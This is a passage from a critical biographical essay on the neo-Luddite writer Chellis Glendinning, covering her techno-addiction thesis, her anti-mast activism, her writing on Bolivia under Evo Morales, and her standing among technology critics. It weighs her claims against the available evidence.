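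Glendinning's main example is her own life. She writes that her father, a doctor, abused her and her brother in childhood, and that she had no memory of it for about forty years, until the memories came back in therapy. She traces the violence through earlier generations to Puritan New England, the European witch burnings and the first farms. Psychologists have argued since the 1990s about whether people can lose such memories and later recover them accurately, and an outsider can't settle what happened in her family. Even if all her memories are accurate, one family's history can't show that agriculture caused the abuse.

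Glendinning treats addiction as the next stage, and in a 1993 essay she takes her description of it from Craig Nakken, an addiction specialist at Rutgers. In his account, a person who has lost a sense of meaning and connection compulsively tries to replace it with a substance or an experience, loses control, and eventually breaks down. Glendinning lists symptoms, including denial, dishonesty, grandiosity and a need for control, and finds all of them in industrial society. She thinks executives who promote technology to keep their power show them most plainly, but that everyone has them because everyone grew up inside the system. She calls the condition techno-addiction and compares public awareness of it to awareness of alcoholism in the 1950s, when everybody drank and Alcoholics Anonymous was an embarrassment.

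*My Name Is Chellis, and I'm in Recovery from Western Civilization* proposes recovery as the remedy, which Kirkus Reviews describes as a programme of therapy, ritual and trance for reconnecting with animals, plants and ancestors. Glendinning rejects healing that helps people adjust to technological life. In her view, recovery has to include how people build communities, make decisions and produce things.

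### Can a society be an addict?

The idea was not entirely hers. The psychotherapist Anne Wilson Schaef had published *When Society Becomes an Addict* in 1987, and Glendinning had clients attending recovery meetings. In Resilience's 2024 interview *The Addiction Afflicting Billions*, she is much more modest about the diagnosis than in the book, calling it "a worthy stab" and saying such interpretations are never complete.

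Clinicians diagnose addiction by comparing a patient with other people; an alcoholic, for example, can't stop after two glasses as most drinkers can. If everyone in an industrial society is an addict, the only people left to compare them with are outside that society. A society also has no single will that could lose control of itself. Rex Weyler's version of the argument, in *Ecological Trauma and Common Addiction*, illustrates the difficulty.

 

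Weyler, an environmental writer, compares the world to an alcoholic whose drinking has increased sevenfold during therapy, because the yearly rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide went from 0.5 parts per million in 1991 to 3.6 in 2017. His figures exaggerate the trend, since the rise averaged about 1.5 parts per million a year in the 1990s and about 2.4 in the 2010s. The trend is still bad, but a simpler explanation is that each country gets the full benefit of the fuel it burns and suffers only part of the damage, so all of them can burn too much without any compulsion.

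Glendinning also conflates craving a technology with needing it. Someone who drives to work in a town without buses depends on a car, but a bus service would help them and addiction treatment would not. She partly concedes this in the 2024 interview, saying that taking part in the technological system is often necessary for survival.

The claim about denial is the weakest part. If denial is a symptom, anyone who disputes the diagnosis seems to confirm it, and Glendinning had already responded this way to the radio caller who wanted her mammogram. However, psychiatry has moved somewhat closer to her view since 1994. The American diagnostic manual has classed gambling as an addiction since 2013, and the World Health Organization now recognises gaming disorder. Both diagnoses apply to a minority who come to serious harm, so they support the idea that some people are addicted to some technologies,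 but not that a civilisation is.

### Were land-based peoples better off?

Part of Glendinning's account is sound. The skeletons of many early farmers are shorter and show more disease than those of the foragers before them. According to a count in the 1960s, !Kung adults in the Kalahari spent under twenty hours a week getting food, although tool-making and housework brought their total work above forty.

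Other parts are romantic. In 2007, Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan compared death rates among hunter-gatherers and found that roughly four in ten children died before the age of fifteen, though those who reached middle age could often expect to live into their sixties or seventies. When Mills, Glendinning and Sale discussed life with less technology in their 2009 conversation, Mills said people would have to accept pain and short lives. Glendinning answered that history was full of peoples who had lived long and graciously. Both were partly right, but Mills was more willing to acknowledge the drawbacks. Nobody has records from before farming that could test the claim that nature-based people had little mental illness.

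In the same conversation, Glendinning accepted Sale's theory that the break with nature came about 70,000 years ago, when a volcanic eruption chilled the climate and forced people to become more aggressive. This undermines her own book, because if the trauma is that old, the hunter-gatherers of 10,000 years ago were already suffering from it and can't be its example of health.

The *Kirkus* reviewer wondered whether Glendinning's rejection of everything since the Stone Age was "a metaphor that has gotten out of control". The reviewer also asked why she blamed only Western civilisation. That is a fair question, because her argument starts with farming, which people in China and Mexico also took up. Glendinning admits that the details of recovery are unclear, but an account of it can hardly omit that foraging probably never supported more than about ten million people.

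*Booklist*'s reviewer called the book "nothing short of revolutionary". Paul Mobbs, a British environmental consultant, defends it in Resilience's *My Name Is Chellis and I'm in Recovery from Western Civilization* (2022). He read it in the mid-1990s, when he thought environmental groups were giving up their basic demands in exchange for influence, and the book persuaded him that they were helping to preserve the system they opposed. He also says that he had already perceived everything he found in it and that its value was in letting him say it aloud, which may be the best description of how the book affects sympathetic readers.

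### Ecopsychology

The book made Glendinning one of the early figures in ecopsychology, the study and treatment of the mental and emotional ties between people and the rest of nature. Paul Shepard's *Nature and Madness* (1982) was a forerunner of the field, and Roszak coined the word in 1992. Glendinning combined their ideas with the language of trauma and addiction. She also wrote a chapter for the 1995 anthology *Ecopsychology*, which Roszak edited with two colleagues.

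Glendinning and the field of ecopsychology then diverged. She says ecopsychologists sought academic acceptance and concentrated on individual therapy, while she wanted to know how people should live. Researchers have since linked time in green places with better mood and health, but that is a much smaller claim than hers.

### Chimayó, *Off the Map* and *Chiva*

By the mid-1990s Glendinning was living in northern New Mexico, and she settled in Chimayó, a village of chile fields and weavers. Her next two books are set there. Spain and Mexico had granted common land to villages in the region, but after the United States took the territory in 1848, much of that land passed to speculators and the federal government. This closely resembled the enclosure of English common land, and it gave her a present-day example of what she thought the Luddites had lost.

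*Off the Map* (1999) is about empire. Glendinning argues that a global economy run from the United States takes cheap labour and raw materials from poorer countries and uses debt to keep them dependent. She treats maps as tools of possession and her father's abuse as imperialism within a family. A horseback ride with Snowflake Martinez, a Chicano cowboy campaigning for the return of ancestral land, links the book's parts.

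In its review of *Off the Map* (1999), Publishers Weekly found Glendinning's childhood story moving but doubted that calling her father an "imperialist" explained anything. It also noted that her timeline of American-backed violence left out Soviet and Chinese oppression, and that Martinez remained a faceless emblem. The last criticism is serious because the book is supposed to defend people like him. Laura Weisberg reviewed the book much more favorably for the Southwest Research and Information Center, a New Mexico environmental group. She read Glendinning's recovery as evidence that the Earth could recover too. The National Federation of Press Women gave the book an award in 2000.

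Chimayó fits awkwardly with the argument of *My Name Is Chellis* (1994). People there irrigate, keep animals and put up fences, so by the book's account they live after the original trauma. Glendinning had widened her standard of comparison from hunter-gatherers to any community that lives mainly from its own land. The new standard is more useful because people can visit such communities, but under it farming is much less to blame.

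*Chiva* (2005), named after street slang for heroin, is about literal addiction. According to its publisher, New Society Publishers, the book combines three stories: the village's revolt in the late 1990s against dealers who had terrorised it since the 1970s, Glendinning's relationship with one of those dealers, and the workings of the world heroin trade. It also won a Press Women award. Glendinning argues that colonisation and drug abuse are connected, and that recovery depends on restoring a culture that can sustain itself. The anthropologist Angela Garcia, who worked at a detoxification clinic in the same valley, also linked heroin to the loss of land in *The Pastoral Clinic* (2010). This gives Glendinning's argument better support than her idea of techno-addiction had, but many dispossessed places have no heroin epidemic, and cheap supply must be part of the explanation.

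### Nuclear work in New Mexico

Chimayó is about twenty miles from Los Alamos, where scientists built the first atomic bombs. Glendinning served on the advisory board of Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety, a Santa Fe group that monitors the laboratory and the movement of nuclear waste. According to *Glendinning, Chellis*, she also guest-edited an issue of the journal *Race, Poverty and the Environment*, "Burning Fires: Nuclear Technology and Communities of Color". The subject followed naturally from *When Technology Wounds*. The survivors she had met in the 1980s included a Navajo uranium miner and Hispanic veterans of the atomic tests. In the 1979 ritual, however, she had presented nuclear danger as something everyone shared equally. In 1997 the Rio Arriba County Commission gave her its Zero Injustice Award.

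### The wireless masts

Glendinning's other local campaign was against mobile-phone masts. She reports that a company planned eleven, one on the roof of each school in the district, and that the village united and stopped the plan. A year later, she says, T-Mobile put up a mast in the historic plaza overnight. She is the only source for these events, but she describes the law more or less correctly. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 bars local governments from rejecting a mast because of the effects of its radio emissions if those emissions meet federal limits, so opponents must object on other grounds.

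In her early-2000s essay on mobile phones, Glendinning says that everyone now lives "inside a planetary microwave oven". She says studies link phones and masts to brain tumours, leukaemia, heart disease, multiple sclerosis, Alzheimer's disease, miscarriage and infertility, among other conditions. By 2009 she was describing cancers and heart attacks as results of exposure. The oven comparison is misleading because an oven concentrates hundreds of watts inside a metal box, while the signal from a mast spreads out and weakens quickly. A phone held to the ear usually exposes the head far more than a mast does.

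In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed radio-frequency fields as "possibly carcinogenic", mainly because some studies had found more brain tumours among the heaviest phone users. Evidence from human studies has since become more reassuring. Ken Karipidis and colleagues reviewed 63 studies for the WHO in 2024 and concluded, with moderate certainty, that mobile phones probably do not increase the risk of brain tumours. They concluded with the same certainty that broadcasting antennas and phone masts probably do not increase the risk of childhood leukaemia. The evidence also suggested that masts do not increase the risk of childhood brain tumours, but with low certainty. In experiments on symptoms such as headaches, volunteers generally can't tell whether a transmitter is on, and those who believe it is on may feel ill even when it is off.

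Animal studies are less comforting. A WHO-commissioned review in 2025 found strong evidence that exposure causes certain heart and brain tumours in male rats, and another found fewer pregnancies when males had been exposed. Many of these experiments used doses far above what a mast delivers. However, some scientists dispute the reassuring reviews of human studies. It is reasonable to continue the research and to keep a phone away from one's head. But none of this evidence comes close to supporting Glendinning's list, and the evidence so far is against her on the masts above the classrooms, which were her strongest reason for alarm.

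## Bolivia, later writing and standing among technology critics

Glendinning moved from New Mexico to Bolivia around 2010, in her early sixties. According to the introduction to her book *Sucre, Bolivia* (2019), the idea went back to 2005, when Tom Hayden, a leader of the 1960s student movement, urged her to fly there with him for the election of Evo Morales, who became the country's first indigenous president. In a 2024 interview with Resilience, she said she first came in 2006. Some biographical notes date her residence from that year, but she was still writing from Chimayó in 2008 and 2009, so the 2006 trip was probably a visit. By December 2010 she was writer-in-residence at the Asociación Jakaña in Cochabamba. She later moved to Sucre and, according to a February 2020 byline, was a citizen of both the United States and Bolivia.

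She recalled in 2024 that when she first came to Bolivia, nobody she knew there had a car or a mobile phone, donkeys were common on city streets, and no one asked what you did for a living. This must describe her friends more than the country, which already had about three mobile subscriptions for every ten people. Her memory has also softened a little, since in a 2013 essay for CounterPunch she describes a man in Cochabamba who did ask what she did, and who threw up his hands in disdain when she said she was a writer.

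The same essay describes a village along a single dirt road. The land on the hill side was communal and the land on the river side was private, but anyone could pick from anyone's fields for their own use. It was the kind of land-based community she had admired in Chimayó, and it still had its commons. The women were relearning to weave, so the village had evidently let some of its traditions lapse and was trying to revive them.

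She writes frankly about poverty in her essay on Sucre. Behind the white house fronts, adobe walls crumble onto termite-eaten floors because the owners can't afford repairs. Errands take longer than they would in a country where people do everything online, but she thinks the friendships with newspaper sellers and waitresses are worth the time. That may well be true for a writer who chose to live there, though someone who had no choice might value the time differently.

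### The case against Morales's modernisation

By the end of 2010 Glendinning had turned against Morales. In *The techno-fantasies of Evo Morales* (Resilience, 2010), she accuses him of pursuing the industrial growth he denounced abroad. Her examples include lithium for car batteries, dams that would displace whole villages, an iron mine, a search for uranium with Iran, a telecommunications satellite, and a 300-kilometre highway through a forest reserve with some 60 indigenous communities. She writes that when Morales hosted a climate conference near Cochabamba that April, the government hid freshly cut trees under tarpaulins and built a luxury hotel in a town of adobe huts.

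She takes part of her explanation from Langdon Winner, who argued that technology escapes democratic control because people see it as an inevitable part of progress. She takes the rest from Andrew Schmookler's *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984), which argues that once one society seeks power over others, its neighbours have to submit, join it or become powerful themselves. Schmookler's idea is more favourable to Morales than the essay's title is, because a president isn't living in a fantasy if his poor country has to industrialise to keep its independence.

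Glendinning quotes Morales asking what Bolivia was going to live off, and she has no answer. The *Los Angeles Times* reviewer had asked her much the same question in 1990. According to official figures, the share of Bolivians in poverty fell from about 60 per cent in 2005 to about 35 per cent in 2018, and gas revenue paid for much of what the government did. Anyone arguing against extraction in Bolivia has to address this, though it doesn't justify a road through a reserve.

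Her central charge has scholarly support. In *From Enron to Evo*, a study of indigenous peoples and a pipeline that Enron and Shell built, Hindery also found surprising similarities between Morales's policies and the free-market reforms before him. Glendinning's objection to the satellite is much weaker. She feared that it would spread radiation over the countryside, but its signal comes from 36,000 kilometres up and is far fainter at the ground than a phone's. Several of the other projects came to little. She repeated a forecast of $902 million in battery sales between 2011 and 2014, but Bolivia didn't open an industrial-scale lithium plant until December 2023. The Indian company behind the iron mine pulled out in 2012.

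The highway became a national crisis. Glendinning's *The largest gathering of humanity in the history of Bolivia* (2012) follows some 700 indigenous marchers who set out for La Paz on 15 August 2011, many of them in flip-flops. On 25 September police attacked their camp with tear gas and batons, bound people with duct tape and took about 300 away. The march had grown to 3,000 when it reached the capital on 19 October. Enormous crowds met it with flags and brass music, though Glendinning gives no count to support her title. Morales cancelled the road.

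The article *Extraction, Protest and Indigeneity in Bolivia* confirms the raid and the crisis that followed, but raises the question of whether accounts of the dispute have oversimplified the people in it. Glendinning's account does oversimplify them, since some communities in and around the reserve wanted the road, and a march in favour of it arrived in La Paz the same month her letter came out. She also says, without giving a source, that the road was for carrying Brazilian petroleum to Chile's ports and on to American cars. But she was right to warn that the government was already backpedalling. In 2017 Morales signed a law removing the reserve's special protection.

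### *Luddite.com* on surveillance and democracy

Glendinning put together the 2012 blog *Luddite.com* partly from older work, so in one chapter she lives in Chimayó and in another she describes living in an adobe hut on the Bolivian high plain. There she drove a 1978 Jeep that ran on natural gas and walked a quarter of a mile through tall grass to go online.

The blog's argument about surveillance dates from June 2008, near the end of George W. Bush's presidency. It starts from the political theorist Sheldon Wolin's idea of "inverted totalitarianism", a system in which corporations and the state hold total power without appearing to. They need no camps and can leave dissenters alone as long as the dissent has no effect. Glendinning thought technology was missing from this account, and she called the combination techno-fascism.

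Some of the mechanisms she describes are obvious, such as intercepted calls, cameras and rigged voting machines. She is more interested in what she calls inverted mechanisation, in which citizens accept each new technology because they take it for progress. She argues that regulators serve the industry they are supposed to control, and that companies can pay for publicity and endless lawsuits while people made ill by their products raise money with bake sales. Eventually the systems grow so large that they change what people think they need, and crossing a continent in a few hours comes to seem necessary. She therefore sees a change of government as only a start, and wants a reorganisation into smaller regional economies.

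This is better than most of what she wrote about computers in 1990, because readers can check each step. The bake sales are a fair description of many local campaigns, but she names no election stolen by tampering with a machine. In another chapter, Glendinning claims that hardly a conversation on the planet goes undocumented. A year later, Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the US National Security Agency was collecting records of who called whom for a large share of American phone calls, though it was not recording all of those calls. Her claim was exaggerated, but it was closer to the truth than many readers would have thought in 2012.

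She is less careful with deadlines. She writes that scientists warned in 1988 that humanity had ten years left, and that nobody had the courage to mention it when the time ran out. Her note cites the climate scientist James Hansen's testimony to the Senate that June. His three main conclusions were that the Earth was warming, that greenhouse gases were very probably the cause and that heatwaves were becoming more likely. None of them set a ten-year limit. She had also lived through Paul Ehrlich's forecast that the oceans would be dead by 1979. She treats the missed deadline as further evidence of denial, though it might have made her doubt the next one.

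### The novels and the memoir

*Objetos* (2018) was her first novel and her first book in Spanish. Resilience's author page lists nine books, which seems to include the blog and a published lecture. In 2020 she was working on a novel about women in the Chaco War, which Bolivia fought against Paraguay from 1932 to 1935. This is probably *Tazas de té y ametralladoras* ("Teacups and Machine Guns"), which was still forthcoming at the time of the 2024 interview. She has also published poetry, and a theatre in Santa Fe staged her folk opera about immigration, *De Un Lado Al Otro*, in 2007.

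Glendinning's *In the Company of Rebels* (2019) is a memoir made up of 46 portraits of activists and radical thinkers she had met in the United States and Bolivia since the 1960s. In a review with the same title, Jonah Raskin (2019) calls the book honourable and sometimes funny. Raskin, who had written a life of the activist Abbie Hoffman, notes that it leaves out the Yippies, the Black Panthers, and the union organisers who fought their bosses in factories. The absence of union organisers is odd in a book by a writer who called herself a Luddite.

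Raskin also thought Glendinning would have been less shocked by the digital revolution if she had listened to Huxley, Orwell and Doris Lessing. Glendinning had half conceded the point in her blog, where she recalls that the critics of the 1990s announced that new technologies would do more damage than the industrial revolution had, yet had no idea what this would mean for their own lives. Raskin suggested that she use her next book to explain why she had moved to Bolivia.

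### The fall of Morales

Morales resigned and fled to Mexico in November 2019, after three weeks of protest over an election in which he had claimed a fourth term. Glendinning's *What Came Down in Bolivia* (2020) is a joyful account of his fall. A man on a bicycle whispered the news to her as he passed, and that night police danced through the crowds in Sucre's main square. She calls his government a dictatorship that had taken over the courts, bought up hundreds of community radio and television stations, enriched itself from cocaine and sometimes killed its critics.

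Her complaint about the courts holds up. In 2016 Bolivians voted by 51 per cent to 49 to keep the limit on presidential terms. The Constitutional Court then let Morales run again, ruling that the limit violated his human rights. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights rejected that reasoning in 2021. Glendinning leaves out the Constitutional Court's ruling, although it helps her case. Her claim about cocaine goes further than the evidence. An American court convicted one of Morales's former anti-drug chiefs of trafficking, and American prosecutors later charged another. That is serious corruption in the police, but it doesn't show that the government itself ran the trade. She also says that the government killed critics, but she names no victim.

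Glendinning accepts the account of electoral fraud given by auditors from the Organization of American States, who reported deliberate manipulation of the count. Within days of her essay, two researchers published an analysis that found no statistical evidence of fraud, and later academic work found errors in the organisation's statistics. These studies don't explain the hidden servers and forged signatures that the auditors also found. Whether any of these irregularities changed the result is still disputed.

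Her denial that there was a coup is misleading. The head of the armed forces publicly suggested that Morales resign, after police across the country had mutinied, but she writes that a loyal commander merely warned him that somebody might assassinate him. People can reasonably disagree about whether to call these events a coup, but they need to know about them to judge.

She also says the protest movement was committed to nonviolence until Morales left. CounterPunch's *Evo Morales and the Rights of Mother Earth* (2019) describes how a mob attacked Patricia Arce, the mayor of Vinto, for supporting him. They cut off her hair, drenched her in red paint, pushed her barefoot through the streets and made her kneel to sign a resignation. This was four days before Morales himself resigned. In the ten days after he did, security forces killed about twenty people at Sacaba and Senkata, where his supporters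 were protesting. Glendinning's essay mentions neither place, though a photo caption gives a total of 33 deaths. This is the worst omission in her later work, coming from someone who had once written with great sympathy about veterans who believed their own government had harmed them.

She expected foreign leftists to disagree with her, and quoted the poet Margaret Randall, whose friends in Bolivia all opposed Morales while those elsewhere supported him. But Randall's friends in Bolivia were not typical of the country. Glendinning had relied on a similar group in *Decepción* ("Disappointment", 2013), set at a cantina table in Cochabamba with a cowboy, a surgeon, an immigration officer and a restaurateur, who had all supported Morales early on and were now middle class. They had become disillusioned with him, but he won re-election easily in 2014, and his party won again without him in October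 2020, with 55 per cent of the vote.

### The 2024 interview

Richard Heinberg, who writes about energy and the limits to growth, interviewed Glendinning by email in June 2024. He had once sent her a fan letter, and they belonged to the same online network of technology critics. She told him that much of the Bolivia she had first known was gone. She said that everyone walked around staring at screens, factories were replacing family farms, and people secretly longed to live like people in rich countries. Five years earlier, in her essay on Sucre, she had called Bolivia a dream come true for believers in small communities. The country can't have changed that much in five years, so her mood or her subject must account for some of the difference.

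She accused the government of paying delinquents to burn the rainforest for coca fields and industrial farms. *Deforestation in Bolivia*, written during the 2019 fires, when more than a million hectares had burned, also blames government policy, but for promoting the clearing of forest for agriculture. Farmers whom the government encourages to clear land don't need to be paid to set fires. Glendinning also spoke of dictatorship and manipulated elections. The year after she spoke, the governing party lost the presidency at the polls and handed over power.

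Glendinning said that her opinion columns in national newspapers had put her in danger, and that when she applied for citizenship, someone began stealing her rubbish and hacked her computer. She is the only source for this. Since she was a citizen by February 2020, it probably happened under Morales or soon after he fell. Surveillance of a foreign critic is believable, but people in poor cities also go through rubbish for things to sell, and the state did grant her citizenship.

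Heinberg asked Glendinning what gave her hope. She replied that she no longer thought much about it, and credited the writer Derrick Jensen with showing that hope distracts people from reality. Instead, she looked for meaning in doing whatever needed to be done. As an example, she recalled a busy Saturday in San Francisco decades earlier, when debris had blocked a car and the drivers behind it were honking while people on the pavement stared. She walked into the road and cleared the debris. She also recommended paying for a stranger's medicine, buying from local farmers, and throwing costume parties.

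In 1979 Glendinning wanted people to face their fear so that they would act together to prevent a war. By 2024 she valued small acts done almost anonymously, partly because public ones had become risky. These acts are far less ambitious than dismantling six classes of technology, but she thinks that clearing a road revives a sense of common responsibility that mass society has suppressed. That claim is modest and quite possibly true. The conversation covers screens and phone masts but not artificial intelligence, which by then dominated most arguments about technology.

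### Who revived the Luddites?

Kirkpatrick Sale gave Glendinning her most prominent recognition. His survey of the movement, *The Neo-Luddites* (The Anarchist Library), opens with her manifesto and calls it remarkable. He finds the same spirit in about three dozen American victims' groups, in French farmers who blocked roads with burning tires, and in half a million Indians who demonstrated against a trade agreement in 1993. His closest parallel to the Luddite uprising of 1811 is a coal mine in eastern India, where machines replaced men who had used baskets to load railway cars. Police killed one man during the protests. Somebody disabled the machines, but the company repaired or replaced them, and the jobs were lost.

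Sale was Glendinning's friend and collaborator, and he doesn't show that anyone in these protests had read her. Many of the campaigns were older than the manifesto. Few of the protesters called themselves Luddites, and critics applied the word to the French farmers. Sale more cautiously describes the manifesto as an attempt to give such people legitimacy, which seems about right.

A 1998 essay in the magazine *Books and Culture* credits Glendinning with formally reviving the word "Luddite". The qualifier "formally" is needed because other writers had defended the Luddites well before 1990. The historian E. P. Thompson restored their reputation in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963). In his 1977 book, Winner proposed a kind of Luddism as a method of inquiry, in which people would stop using a technology for a time to learn how it had affected them. His proposal was more cautious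 than the dismantling Glendinning later called for, because people could start using the technology again.

The historian David Noble defended the Luddites in 1983 articles later collected in *Progress Without People*. He had studied automated machine tools and concluded that managers favoured a design that took control away from skilled machinists. He admired the Luddites for judging machines by their present effects on people rather than by promised benefits. In 1984 the novelist Thomas Pynchon asked in the *New York Times* whether it was "O.K. to be a Luddite". He traced Luddite feeling through *Frankenstein* and *King Kong*, and looked forward to a day when artificial intelligence, molecular biology and robotics would converge and surprise even the powerful.

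Unlike either of them, Glendinning wrote a list of principles and invited readers to join a movement. She also brought in people whose grievance was an illness rather than a lost job. But Noble's argument is stronger, because he identified a particular machine, the alternative that managers had passed over, and the people who gained from the choice. In her manifesto, Glendinning asks who gains and who loses, but she answers for whole classes of technology in a sentence each.

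In *Against Technology* (2006), Steven Jones disputes the neo-Luddites' claim to the name. He argues that the original Luddites worked with machines every day and broke particular ones in a labour dispute, and that modern writers turned this into a philosophy about technology in general. The criticism fits Glendinning, who interpreted the Luddites of 1811 through Mumford's ideas. She has a partial defence, because the Luddites themselves wrote of putting down machinery "hurtful to Commonality", which is close to her question about who loses from a technology.

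More recent defenders of the Luddites have mostly followed Noble's approach. Gavin Mueller's *Breaking Things at Work* (2021) and Brian Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* (2023) are about workers, owners and control of the workplace, and Merchant compares the weavers with people who work for Uber and Amazon. Arguments over artificial intelligence have brought such books new readers. The books' case doesn't depend on Glendinning's ideas about psychic numbing or a 10,000-year-old trauma, and people who like computers can accept it.

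Glendinning is also known for work outside technology criticism. The University of New Mexico's guide to her papers describes her as best known for ecopsychology, and *Environmental Activists*, a 2001 reference book, gives her an entry. The Santa Fe collection holds two linear feet of material from 1972 to 2009. More of her papers are at the University of Michigan, in the Labadie Collection of radical history, which also holds Ted Kaczynski's papers. The Michigan material dates from 1890 to 2008, so neither collection covers her years in Bolivia.
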